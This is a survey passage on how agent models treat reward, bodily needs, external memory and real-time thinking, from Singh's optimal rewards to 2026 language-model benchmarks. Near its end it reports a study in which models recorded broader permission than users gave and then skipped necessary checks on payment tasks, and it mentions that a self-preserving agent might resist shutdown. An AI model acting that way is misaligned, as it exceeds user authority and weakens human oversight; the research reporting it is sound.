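If the critic is always inside the organism, the rewards for winning at backgammon and for satisfying curiosity both come from the internal environment. Barto and Şimşek accept that in this sense "all reward is intrinsic". They therefore use "extrinsic" for rewards designed for one problem and "intrinsic" for rewards that help with a wide range of problems.

In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan object to treating "intrinsic" as a synonym for "internal". A child who does homework to avoid punishment by their parents has an external and extrinsic motive. A child who does it to get a dream job one day has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic because the homework is a means to something else. A child who does homework for fun has an internal and intrinsic motive.

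Oudeyer and Kaplan propose calling a motive intrinsic if its reward depends on comparing pieces of information, such as what the agent expected and what it observed, regardless of what the information means. By this definition, seeking surprises is intrinsic, but seeking food to keep the body in balance is not, even though hunger arises inside the body.

Singh and colleagues agree that the boundary between internal and external environments cannot separate intrinsic from extrinsic motivation. A monkey's interest in a mechanical puzzle depends partly on the puzzle, and the appeal of food depends partly on how hungry the animal is. They think the difference is one of degree, and that a reward is more extrinsic the more directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to evolutionary success.

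### Searching for the best reward

To study where rewards come from, Singh and colleagues separated reward from fitness. Fitness is what the designer, or evolution, cares about. Reward is the signal the agent learns from. The optimal reward function is the one that leads the agent to the highest expected fitness:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions being considered, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of a lifetime history $h$. The average is over a range of environments and the possible histories of the agent learning in them. Because $\mathcal{R}$ includes reward functions that copy fitness, the best reward function does at least as well as those.

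In one experiment, the agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid with two boxes, and its fitness was the number of times it ate. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step. In one version, the boxes contained food only during the second half of the agent's 20,000-step life. Of the 54,000 reward functions Singh and colleagues evaluated, the best gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box had just been opened and −0.05 otherwise, so opening boxes was worthwhile even when they were empty. By the time food appeared, the agent knew how to reach and open the boxes.

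That reward function also gave 0.5 for eating with both boxes open, but only 0.3 with one open. This encouraged the agent to run back and forth between the boxes. An open box took ten steps on average to close and refill, while the trip to the other box was usually shorter. Across 200 sampled environments, the agent ate more on average with this reward than with any reward that depended only on eating.

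In the other experiment, a bird searched for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor, and the bird could see a worm only from the same square. The reward function had two terms, one for eating and one for choosing an action that the bird had not recently taken in its current square. The second term was $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there, so it is 0.5 after two steps and 0.99 after a hundred.

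| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on less recent actions | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating did much worse than one that moved at random. Its model treated the current observation as a complete description of the world, so it predicted worms where the bird had eaten them before, and the bird got stuck. The best reward kept the bird moving systematically through the corridors, although it did not correct the model. A record of the bird's recent actions made this possible, and that record was part of the internal environment.

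### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis tested whether the gain came from the agent's limitations. They let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. With no planning, the bird acted at random under any reward. When it planned eight or more steps ahead, it could always find the worm, so the designer's own reward was already the best possible. Between these extremes, a different reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

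Sorg and colleagues also tested other limitations. In the Dark Room, the agent's location sensor could not distinguish two squares in the middle of the grid. With the designer's reward, the agent kept entering and leaving the dark area on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward penalised errors in the agent's model, so the agent took the long way round. In the Windy world, a fan blew the agent away from the food, but the agent's model did not account for the connection between the wind and the food's location.

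| World | Designer's reward | Best reward found | Stronger comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | Below 0.0001 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark Room | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Windy | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

The figures are worms eaten per step over 200,000 steps. In the world with the hidden worm, the comparison agent kept track of where it had already looked and planned accordingly. In the other two worlds, the best agent avoided the squares that were hard to model.

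Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without such limits never needs a reward different from the designer's. The free computation assumption removes one of these limits, the one on planning, so it leaves out one reason why an organism's rewards might differ from what evolution selects for.

### Agents with bodily needs

More recent work defines reward by the state of the body. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes a framework in which each bodily variable has a set point. The drive measures how far the body is from its set points, and reward is the reduction in drive. Suppose the can robot's set point is 80% charge. Charging from 40% to 60% reduces the drive from 40 to 20, so the reward is 20. Charging from 80% to 100% adds the same amount but raises the drive from 0 to 20, so the reward is −20.

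The agent then maximises reward by keeping its body near the set points. If it eventually reaches them, its total reward with discount factor $\gamma$ is

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\,(d_t - d_{t+1}) = d_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t d_{t+1}$$

The starting drive $d_0$ is fixed, so a larger total reward means smaller deviations along the way. Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and the last term disappears, so every route to the set points gives the same total reward.

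The full state in this framework combines an internal and an external state, which change in different ways. An agent may know how its body works, for example when it will next be hungry, without knowing where to find food. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) applies this idea to an agent whose health depends on how a social partner responds. One model predicts the partner's response, and another predicts how that response will affect the agent's health. Yoshida and colleagues warn against taking the words "internal" and "external" too literally, because the boundary between an agent and its environment is often hard to define.

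A body can also be partly hidden from the agent. In *Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents* (2026), the agent moves around a 15 × 15 grid, and living and moving use up its bodily reserves. It receives only a compressed reading of these reserves. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (2026) reports that an agent that focused its limited attention on its most urgent bodily needs had about twice the survival of one that spread the same attention evenly.

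In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) studied two agents that both needed food, though only one could reach it. At each step, that agent either ate or passed food to its partner. Each agent's energy had a 10% chance per step of dropping from high to low, and the episode ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps in a row. The agent that could reach the food learned to share only when its own drive included half of its partner's. Seeing its partner's energy was not enough.

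### What stays outside the modelled world

In a later experiment by Yoshida and Man, an agent whose energy fell too low could no longer move, so the state of its body affected what it could do. But nothing in the simulated world could damage the algorithm that trained the agents. When an agent ran out of energy, the episode ended and training could continue with another agent.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, point out that ordinary simulated agents are insulated in this way. They want to make an agent's sensors, policy and actuators part of the environment's state. For example, the agent's vision could blur as its energy runs low, damage could disable a joint or alter its policy, and heat could limit its computation. They argue that such vulnerability would help agents adapt to new situations and care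 for others, but they present a framework, not an experiment. They also acknowledge that an agent motivated to preserve itself might resist shutdown.

Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, instead treat the body as part of the agent because the agent can change it, for example by choosing a different gripper for a task. The objects the robot handles and the people around it remain in the environment. Putting the body inside the agent weakens the assumption of a fixed interface, since a new gripper can change which physical actions are possible.

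Even here, Dong and colleagues place learning in an improvement process outside the agent's normal operation. In the strictest form of self-improvement, the agent would also improve that process, but few of the systems they review do so.

A modeller can therefore redraw the boundary so that the environment includes the can robot's battery, its need for charge and even the wear on its gripper. But the algorithm that updates the robot's policy still runs outside the modelled world, so a flat battery doesn't stop it in the model, although it would stop the chip that runs it in a real robot.

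## Can an agent keep its memory in the environment?

A voltage fault that wipes the can robot's memory chip violates the private state assumption. A modeller can treat the chip's contents, like the battery, as part of the environment. The agent then relies on external memory, information about the past that it recovers by observing the environment instead of storing it internally. It reads the chip as a person reads a shopping list, and it changes the chip's contents by acting.

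### One bit for a forgetful cart

In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999) studied memoryless policies, which choose an action from the current observation alone. In their main example, a cart travels along a line of five locations, from an unloading point to a loading point and back, and earns a reward for returning with a load. The cart cannot see whether it is loaded, so halfway along the line it gets the same observation whether it should go right to fetch a load or left to deliver one.

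One bit of external memory solves the problem. The cart sets the bit to 1 at the unloading point and to 0 at the loading point. In between, it goes right if the bit is 1 and left if it is 0. The policy is still memoryless, because the bit is part of what the cart observes. According to Peshkin and colleagues, with enough bits the best memoryless policy makes the whole system act optimally in a partly hidden world. Some problems need a great many bits, because the agent must distinguish more and more histories as time passes.

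Peshkin and colleagues describe two architectures. One adds a separate action for changing each bit, so $L$ bits add $L$ actions, and every change to the memory takes a step. The other lets each ordinary action also set the whole memory, which multiplies the number of actions by $2^L$. A cart with two moves and three bits has 5 actions in the first design and 16 in the second. The first is usually more practical, and a designer can compensate for the extra steps by not discounting later rewards for them.

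The experiments used the first design, with one bit of memory and separate actions for setting and clearing it. Peshkin and colleagues ran two learning algorithms, SARSA and VAPS, 50 times each, with 1,000 trials per run. Most runs of both settled on the shortest possible trial of nine steps, though a few reached it and then got worse. When a second loading point brought a punishment, VAPS consistently came close to the best policy, but SARSA did not. SARSA penalized every choice in a bad trial equally, while VAPS gave a larger penalty to the unusual choice that had caused the trouble.

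*The act of remembering* (2020) explored the same idea with new forms of external memory. These outperformed LSTMs, a kind of neural network with a learned internal memory, when both used the same learning algorithm.

### What the move restores

The second architecture shows most simply why external memory fits the two-box picture. If $\nu$ is the original environment, $w$ is what the agent writes and $m'$ is what it reads at the next step, the enlarged environment is

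$$\nu'(o'm' \mid h,\,aw) = \nu(o' \mid ha)\,[m' = w]$$

The square bracket equals 1 if the memory contains what the agent wrote and 0 otherwise. Writing to memory is now an ordinary action, and reading from it is part of an ordinary percept. Every possible note still has defined consequences, and different policies can still face the same enlarged environment, so this setup keeps two benefits of separating the agent from the environment.

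The formula can also describe a faulty chip. If a fault flips a one-bit memory 1% of the time, the bracket becomes 0.99 when $m' = w$ and 0.01 otherwise. The fault violated the assumption that the agent's state is private, but here it is ordinary noise in the environment. The learned policy is still inside the agent, and changes to it are a separate problem.

However, the best policy becomes harder to find. A memoryless policy uses only the current observation and the memory, so working backwards requires knowing how likely each hidden situation is when the agent sees a given bit. Those probabilities depend on how the policy uses the bit. For example, a 1 means "empty" only because the cart sets the bit at the unloading point. Witsenhausen's two controllers have the same difficulty. Peshkin and colleagues cite a proof by Michael Littman that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard,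 so no known method solves all large cases quickly.

### Footprints and folded pages

Footprints in snow also record the past, although nobody makes them for that purpose. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, studied such records. They call an observation $o$ an artifact if it guarantees that a particular different observation $o'$ came earlier:

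$$P(O_{t'} = o' \mid O_t = o) = 1 \quad \text{for some } t' < t$$

In one example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. When she later sees the folded page, she can be sure she once saw it unfolded.

Their main theorem concerns a history $H$ that contains both an artifact and the earlier observation it points to. Removing the earlier observation gives a shorter history $H'$ that predicts the next observation just as well:

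$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H')$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof splits the information in $H$ into the information in $H'$ and the information $o'$ adds. Since $o$ is still in $H'$ and determines $o'$, $o'$ adds none. If several artifacts point to different earlier observations, the agent can drop one observation for each.

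The proof requires an artifact that establishes both what the earlier observation was and when it occurred. A page folded at an unknown time would not be enough. Few real traces give this much certainty, and Martin and colleagues leave less reliable ones to later work.

They then tested whether visible marks reduce the capacity a learner needs. The learner moved around a 13 × 13 grid and saw a small image of its surroundings. Each time it reached a hidden goal, it received a reward of 1 and returned to the start. Faint patterns of noise distinguished the squares. A linear learner had 16 to 576 adjustable weights per action, one for each pixel it could see. The table gives the number of times it reached the goal, averaged over 30 runs per setting.

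| Visible marks | Who made them | 16 weights | 64 weights | 256 weights | 400 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 |
| Shortest path to the goal | Designers | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 |
| Path from a random walk | Designers | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 |
| Landmarks | Designers | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 |
| Fading trail | The learner's own movement | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 |

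With the shortest path visible, a learner with 16 weights per action did more than three times as well as one with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the path replaced up to 48 weights per action. But the designers laid that path, and it held no information about the learner's past, so it was more like a signpost than a memory. Under the test, any visible feature counts as external memory if it lets a smaller learner match a larger one. Random paths and landmarks also helped some learners, so those learners were not simply following a route to the goal. The marks may just have made the squares easier to tell apart.

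Only the fading trail came from the learner's own behaviour. The learner left it by moving, with no separate writing action and no reward for leaving a trail. With 256 weights and a trail, it did significantly better than a learner with 400 weights and no trail. However, the learner without a trail did worse with 400 weights than with 256. Over the 256-weight learner without a trail, the advantage falls to 757 arrivals, which is too small to pass the same statistical test, given the reported standard errors. The evidence that a learner benefits from its own trail is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it benefits from a path someone else has laid.

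### When something else edits the record

Anyone who can reach an external record can change it, and accidents can change it too. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) examines the extreme case, in which the environment can replace the agent's entire memory at every step. The first agents it considers have unlimited computing power, like AIXI, and take whatever is in memory to be their true history.

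Such an agent can detect a forgery only by comparing the recorded actions with what its policy would have done after each recorded observation. If the can robot's policy is never to search on a low battery, a record of such a search is false.

But an environment can pass this check and still alter the record. Suppose it interacts with the agent for ten steps without tampering, then deletes the last five from memory and changes the final remaining observation. The agent chose every action left in the record in response to the observations before it. The environment can repeat this forever, and the agent will keep losing half of its experience without noticing.

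With a reliable clock, the agent could tell that the record was too short. Even then, Orseau and Ring argue, some environments can deceive a reward-seeking agent an unlimited number of times. In some environments AIXI stops exploring and a program can predict its actions, so the environment can write a false history with the right length and the right actions. An agent that seeks knowledge instead of reward should be harder to deceive, because its actions never become fully predictable. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment could fool it only a finite number of times, but they do not have a complete proof.

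They prove that an alterable memory can make random choices necessary. Suppose an agent has two actions, and the environment keeps resetting its memory to the same content. The environment records the agent's second action and from then on gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for the other. A deterministic agent sees the same memory each time, so it repeats the same action and earns nothing from then on. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin earns 0.5 per step on average. With a private history, a deterministic agent would switch actions after receiving zeros.

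An agent could instead allow that its memory may be false. Unlike AIXI, such an agent does not know its past actions or even how many steps have passed. To choose an action, it has to predict what it will do with its next memory, but its future self will have to work out which earlier choices could have produced that memory, so each calculation depends on the other.

Orseau and Ring break this circle by treating all past action sequences of the same length as equally likely. The probability of finding memory content $m$ is then

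$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q \sum_t \frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma}\cdot\frac{N_q(m,t)}{|\mathcal{A}|^t}$$

Here $w_q$ is the initial weight of environment $q$, $\gamma_t$ is a discount weight for step $t$, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of the discount weights. The last fraction is the share of all action sequences of length $t$ after which $q$ leaves $m$ in memory. Suppose, for example, that $m$ records three particular actions, each chosen from two options. An environment that accurately copies the agent's actions into memory produces $m$ after one of the eight possible sequences of length three, while an environment that always writes $m$, whatever the agent did, produces it after all eight.

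The formula gives the agent definite beliefs, but it ignores that the agent chose its past actions by following a policy. Orseau and Ring suspect there may be no uniquely correct way to assign these probabilities. In a companion paper, *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), they warn that an agent unaware that its memory could be altered may take serious risks.

### Language models that keep notes

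Agents based on language models now routinely use external memory. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and long tasks exceed that limit. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude models create, read, change and delete files that persist between sessions.

In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to keep such notes. As in Peshkin and colleagues' first architecture, they added file operations to the actions for each task. The tasks involved shopping, repairing software, searching for information and building machine-learning models. Training raised the average success rate from 17.4% to 54.4%. A model trained with only one short file for its notes reached 41.8%. Access to files was not enough by itself, since the rate was only 21.1% when Luo and colleagues excluded memory operations from the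 policy updates.

They also altered the notes directly. They paused the trained agent just after its earlier text had disappeared from view, then made copies of its situation that differed only in the contents of its memory files. Erasing the notes lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points, and substituting notes from another task lowered it by 11.5. This is much stronger evidence of external memory than a visible path that helps a learner, because the agent had written the notes itself in earlier steps and changing them affected how often it succeeded.

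A program can also keep the record for the agent. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) saved every observation and action in a log that the agent could search. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players have to discover, GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% with the log and 24.0% when it relied on its own notes. Erasing the agent's other files before every call to the model lowered the score by about four points when the agent relied on its notes, but made almost no difference when it had the log.

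This log comes close to the complete history that AIXI remembers, but the agent has to find what it needs in the log, whereas AIXI has direct access to its whole history. With the log and only the ability to read files, GPT-5.5 scored 23.1%. Adding text search raised this to 27.2%, and adding the ability to run Python programs raised it to 38.3%.

Notes can mislead an agent even if nobody tampers with them. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, had models do minor coding chores for a user who told them to stop asking for confirmation. The models wrote notes about this and later read them before simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing payments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without a necessary check less than 1% of the time without notes and 35% to 81% of the time with them, depending on the model and the type of task.

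Part of the problem came from how the models wrote their notes. Of 599 notes from five models, 93% recorded broader permission than the user had given, often by turning a single request into a standing rule. But complete transcripts of the original conversations also raised the rate of unsafe actions, to between 10% and 60%, so even an accurate record can lead to bad decisions if the agent applies it to situations it was never meant to cover.

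## What changes when the world does not wait for the agent to think?

An agent needs time to search a long log and more time to reason about what it finds. The turn-taking model leaves out this time, so nothing in the office changes while the can robot's program decides whether to search or recharge.

The travelling salesman problem shows how much computation this can leave uncounted. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, but in Hutter's theory, an agent that knows the distances checks every route internally and outputs the best one in its first cycle. Hutter concedes that the performance of this "solution" is unacceptable.

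*Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Ramstedt and Pal, 2019) describes two ways researchers got around the difficulty when they applied the model to physical control problems. They paused a simulated environment while the agent chose an action, or they made sure the choice took negligible time. An agent working in a real office can't use the first method, and the second is hard with large neural networks because they are slow.

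### Acting first and learning afterwards

A learning agent repeats a cycle of acting, observing, choosing its next action and learning from the last step. In the standard SARSA algorithm, the agent learns after choosing an action but before taking it. *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (Travnik, Mathewson and colleagues, 2018) changes the order so that the agent acts as soon as it has chosen and learns afterwards. Both orders lead to the same choices and updates if the world waits, but if the world keeps moving, the standard agent reacts later because it learns before it acts.

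One test of this used a robot arm that had to stop when it received a signal. Each learning step was lengthened by up to half a second to imitate an agent with more to learn. The reordered algorithm's median reaction time was about half the added delay, because the signal arrived on average halfway through a learning step. The standard algorithm took a full learning step longer to react. In another test, four people pressed a button to stop the arm before it hit an egg. The reordered algorithm failed to stop in time about as often as a hard-wired switch, and the standard one failed more than four times as often.

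Ramstedt and Pal dealt with the time an agent takes to choose. They give the agent exactly one step to do so, and meanwhile the environment responds to the action chosen during the step before:

$$p(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\;\pi(a_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the environment's state and $a_t$ is the action already under way. Ramstedt and Pal proved that this is equivalent to an ordinary turn-based problem whose state includes the pending action. The can robot, for example, would observe the obstacle ahead and the motor command it is carrying out. A modeller can therefore restore turn-taking by moving the pending action into the environment, much as Peshkin and colleagues did with memory. Every action still has defined consequences, and the usual methods for finding the best policy still apply.

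But an algorithm that has to discover this structure from data learns less well. Soft Actor-Critic, a leading algorithm for continuous control, performed worse when Ramstedt and Pal switched its tasks to real time. A version they designed around the structure did better than the original both on the standard tasks and in real time. The method needs an agent that can choose an action within one step. A slower agent would have to split its calculation into stages that each fit within one step.

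### Learning, inaction and delay

Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, considered agents that need many steps to choose. If the environment never pauses, the model has to specify what happens when no action has arrived. They therefore add a default behaviour, such as standing still or repeating the last action. An agent's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy acting at every step, and it has three parts:

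$$\Delta_{\text{realtime}} = \Delta_{\text{learn}} + \Delta_{\text{inaction}} + \Delta_{\text{delay}}$$

The agent loses $\Delta_{\text{learn}}$ through exploration and early mistakes, as it would in a turn-based world. It also loses $\Delta_{\text{inaction}}$ while the default behaviour runs instead of a better action, and $\Delta_{\text{delay}}$ because each action responds to a situation that has since changed.

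Let $\tau$ be the total time, $\tau_M$ the length of an environment step, $\tau_I$ the time between the agent's actions, and $\tau_\theta$ the time the agent needs to work out one action, known as inference time. In the worst case, where the default is always a bad choice, and up to constant factors,

$$\Delta_{\text{inaction}} \approx \frac{\tau}{\tau_I}\cdot\frac{\tau_I-\tau_M}{\tau_M}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{delay}} \gtrsim \frac{\tau}{\tau_I}\,\Big(1-p^{\lceil \tau_\theta/\tau_M\rceil}\Big)$$

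The number $p$ measures how predictable the world is. Each combination of state and action has a most likely next state, and $p$ is the lowest of the probabilities of these most likely states. The exponent is the number of steps that pass during inference, rounded up.

Suppose the world steps every 0.1 seconds, inference takes 0.5 seconds and $p$ is 0.9. An agent that works out one action at a time chooses the action on only one step in five, and a default action fills the other four. If it instead runs five copies of its network, started 0.1 seconds apart, one copy finishes at every step. The starts must be staggered because copies that started together would finish together, and only one of their five actions would count.

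| | One process | Five staggered processes |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 120 | 600 |
| Default steps per minute | 480 | 0 |
| Steps from observation to action | 5 | 5 |
| Delay term per action | 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41 | 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41 |

The single process keeps incurring losses however much the agent learns, because the default runs for eight of every ten steps. This regret from inaction grows in proportion to time. In the best case, regret from learning grows only with the square root of time, so the average loss per second from learning shrinks towards zero.

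Adding more copies does not reduce the regret caused by delay. Only faster inference or a more predictable world would reduce it, and in a fully deterministic world the delay term is zero. The formulas describe how regret grows, not how much reward a particular agent will lose. If the default action is harmless, as when the can robot stands still and waits for cans, acting often on old observations could do more damage than acting rarely.

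Riemer and colleagues tested staggering on Game Boy games running at the console's normal speed of about 60 frames per second, with doing nothing as the default action. In *Pokémon Blue*, agents with 100 million parameters won battles and caught wild Pokémon faster with staggered processes than with one process at a time. The player sets the pace in that game, so quick actions help only if they are good. In *Tetris*, where the pieces keep falling, agents with a million or more parameters did no better than random play when they computed one action at a time. Staggered agents earned much more reward, even with around a billion parameters.

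Results on older Atari games are consistent with the delay term. Even with a long delay, staggered agents beat human scores in *Krull*, which is fairly predictable. In *Boxing*, where the opponent behaves randomly, large models could hardly maintain human-level play. The number of processes needed to eliminate inaction grew roughly in proportion to inference time. Each process had its own processor core, so the experiments show what staggering achieves when hardware is plentiful.

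Staggering the processes also rules out Ramstedt and Pal's way of restoring turn-taking. When a process starts calculating its action, it does not yet have access to the actions that will take effect first, so it cannot include them in its state. The processes are a little like Witsenhausen's controllers, which share a goal but lack some of each other's information.

### Deciding how long to decide

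An agent may also be able to choose how long to think. Suppose it faces the two-door problem again, with a reward of 0.4 behind the left-hand door and an even chance of 1 or 0 behind the right-hand door, but can open only one door. A coded note on the wall reveals the reward behind the right-hand door, and the agent has everything it needs to decode it. If it ignores the note, it should open the right-hand door, for an average of 0.5. If it decodes the note, it can open the right-hand door when the reward there is 1 and the left-hand door otherwise, for an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

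The value of this computation is therefore 0.2, minus what the agent loses in the time it takes. If decoding takes 10 seconds and the agent loses 0.01 per second, its net gain is 0.1. AIXI never has to decide whether a computation is worthwhile, because it loses nothing by computing.

But estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation. If the estimate takes another 15 seconds, the agent ends up with 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45, less than if it had opened the right door at once. It could first estimate whether the estimate is worthwhile, but that would take time too, and the regress has no natural end.

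Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original decision. Programmers stop this regress with simple rules, such as limiting how far ahead a chess program looks or using an anytime algorithm, which improves its answer the longer it runs. These rules work, but Russell and Subramanian see no reason to think they are optimal.

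### The best program for a given machine

Their alternative is to rank programs instead of actions or computations. A perfectly rational agent follows the best of all possible functions from percepts to actions. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine can run:

$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{f} V(f, \mathbf{E}), \qquad l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

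Here $\mathbf{E}$ is a set of environments with a probability for each, $M$ is the machine, and $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs it can run. $V$ is the expected utility of what happens, including anything that happens while the program is still calculating.

The definition depends on a distinction between computable and feasible behaviour. A function is computable if some program eventually produces the right output, and feasible on a machine if some program running on it produces that output at the right time. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it would take perhaps 10⁵⁰ times too long. A computer with limited memory can hold only finitely many chess programs, so at least one of them has the best expected results under tournament rules.

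Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with a machine that reads addresses on letters and must route each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three ways of reading an address. The fast one takes 2 seconds and earns 0.2 on average, the medium one takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. When the next letter arrives, the machine uses the best result it has so far.

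| Program | Deadline at 6 seconds | Deadline at 10 seconds | Deadline equally likely at any time up to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow only | 0 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Fast, then medium, then slow | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the deadline is known, the best program runs only the most accurate method that can finish in time. Running all three methods in order does better than running the slow one alone when the deadline is uncertain, even though the slow one never finishes in that sequence. On a machine twice as fast, the slow method alone would earn about 0.46 and the sequence about 0.44, so the ranking of programs depends on the machine as well as the environment.

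Bounded optimality ends the regress because a program's score includes the effect of any metareasoning it does. A program that spends 15 seconds on a useless estimate scores lower. The designer still has to find the best program, and the time this takes is not part of the model. Russell and Subramanian could construct provably optimal programs only for simple machines and tasks, so bounded optimality loses much of the ability to solve for the optimum that exists when computation is assumed to take no time. It keeps the other alternatives well defined, because every program has an expected utility on a given machine.

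Bounded optimality also keeps most of the separation between agent and environment. The machine produces an output at every clock tick, even if that output is to do nothing, and it affects the environment only through its actions. The model accounts for the time computing takes, but not for heat or other side effects, and the environment does not carry out the machine's computation.

### AIXI*tl* in a hurry

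*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2000) outlines AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable variant of AIXI, which limits computation in a different way. Each candidate policy outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect. During set-up, AIXI*tl* searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps the policies whose estimates are provably never too high. In every cycle, it runs all the remaining policies within its limits on length $l$ and time $t$, then takes the action of the policy with the highest estimate.

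The time per cycle is of the order $t \cdot 2^l$. Even with $l$ at 20 bits, which is far too short for a useful program, a version with $t$ at 0.1 seconds could take about 29 hours to choose a single action. If the world stepped every 0.1 seconds, about a million steps would pass in that time.

Hutter proved that AIXI*tl* does at least as well, by the theory's measure of value, as any policy within the limits that has such a proof. This guarantee compares the two cycle by cycle, so it still assumes that the world waits for each of them to act, even though AIXI*tl*'s computation is limited. In a world that kept moving, a 20-bit policy could act a million times while AIXI*tl* chose once, and the guarantee would no longer show that AIXI*tl* does at least as well.

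### Language models against the clock

Language models often reason at length before they act, so they are a good test of how much it matters whether the environment waits. In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 50 tasks, such as winning a live auction or steering a snake towards apples. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks when the environment paused for it and 14% when the environment kept running. The best result for any model in a running environment was 44%.

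When the environment paused for the model to think, more reasoning helped all six models that Tang and colleagues tested. When the environment kept running, more reasoning helped some models and harmed others, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 16% to 8%. In one board game with a limit of 10 seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit and then spent 12.5 seconds checking coordinates for its first move. An AI judge attributed 41% of the failures to poor handling of time and most of the rest to other causes, such as unfinished attempts or interface mistakes.

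*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark set in a simulated smartphone, had already shown a similar weakness. One of its tasks is to message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best overall score, 42%, but failed on time-sensitive tasks.

A running clock also makes agents harder to compare, because a model's score depends on the servers that run it. Tang and colleagues therefore tried a clock that advances one simulated second for every 64 tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces. A reply of 320 tokens takes five simulated seconds on any hardware. Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of the tasks under this clock, still far below the 70% it completed with the environment paused. Wen, Ye and colleagues also measured time in tokens in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025),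 but warned that comparisons between models may be unfair because models divide text differently.

Wen and colleagues used this clock to test AgileThinker, which combines quick reactions with long plans by running two language models in parallel. One model reasons at length about an earlier state of the game, while the other chooses an action at every step, using the latest observation and the first model's unfinished reasoning. In three games scored from 0 to 1, a purely reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. As time pressure rose, a purely planning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05, and AgileThinker's from 0.90 to 0.58. AgileThinker also scored highest with a real clock, but each step then lasted six minutes, far longer than most physical tasks would allow.

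In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) let several processes of one model read each other's memory while it is still changing. Qwen models could then follow live video, play video games and monitor computer systems without special training. The resulting memory may not match anything the model could have produced by working one step at a time. Such an agent can still exchange timed actions and percepts with its environment, but its actions no longer come from a single chain of reasoning.

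A designer can also move the slow thinking to a time when the world does wait. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, which took about half a second. When the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six types of game. When they kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. The researchers then had GPT-6.1-sol use the time between games to study Jev's failures and write instructions for it, which raised Jev's average to 24.19.

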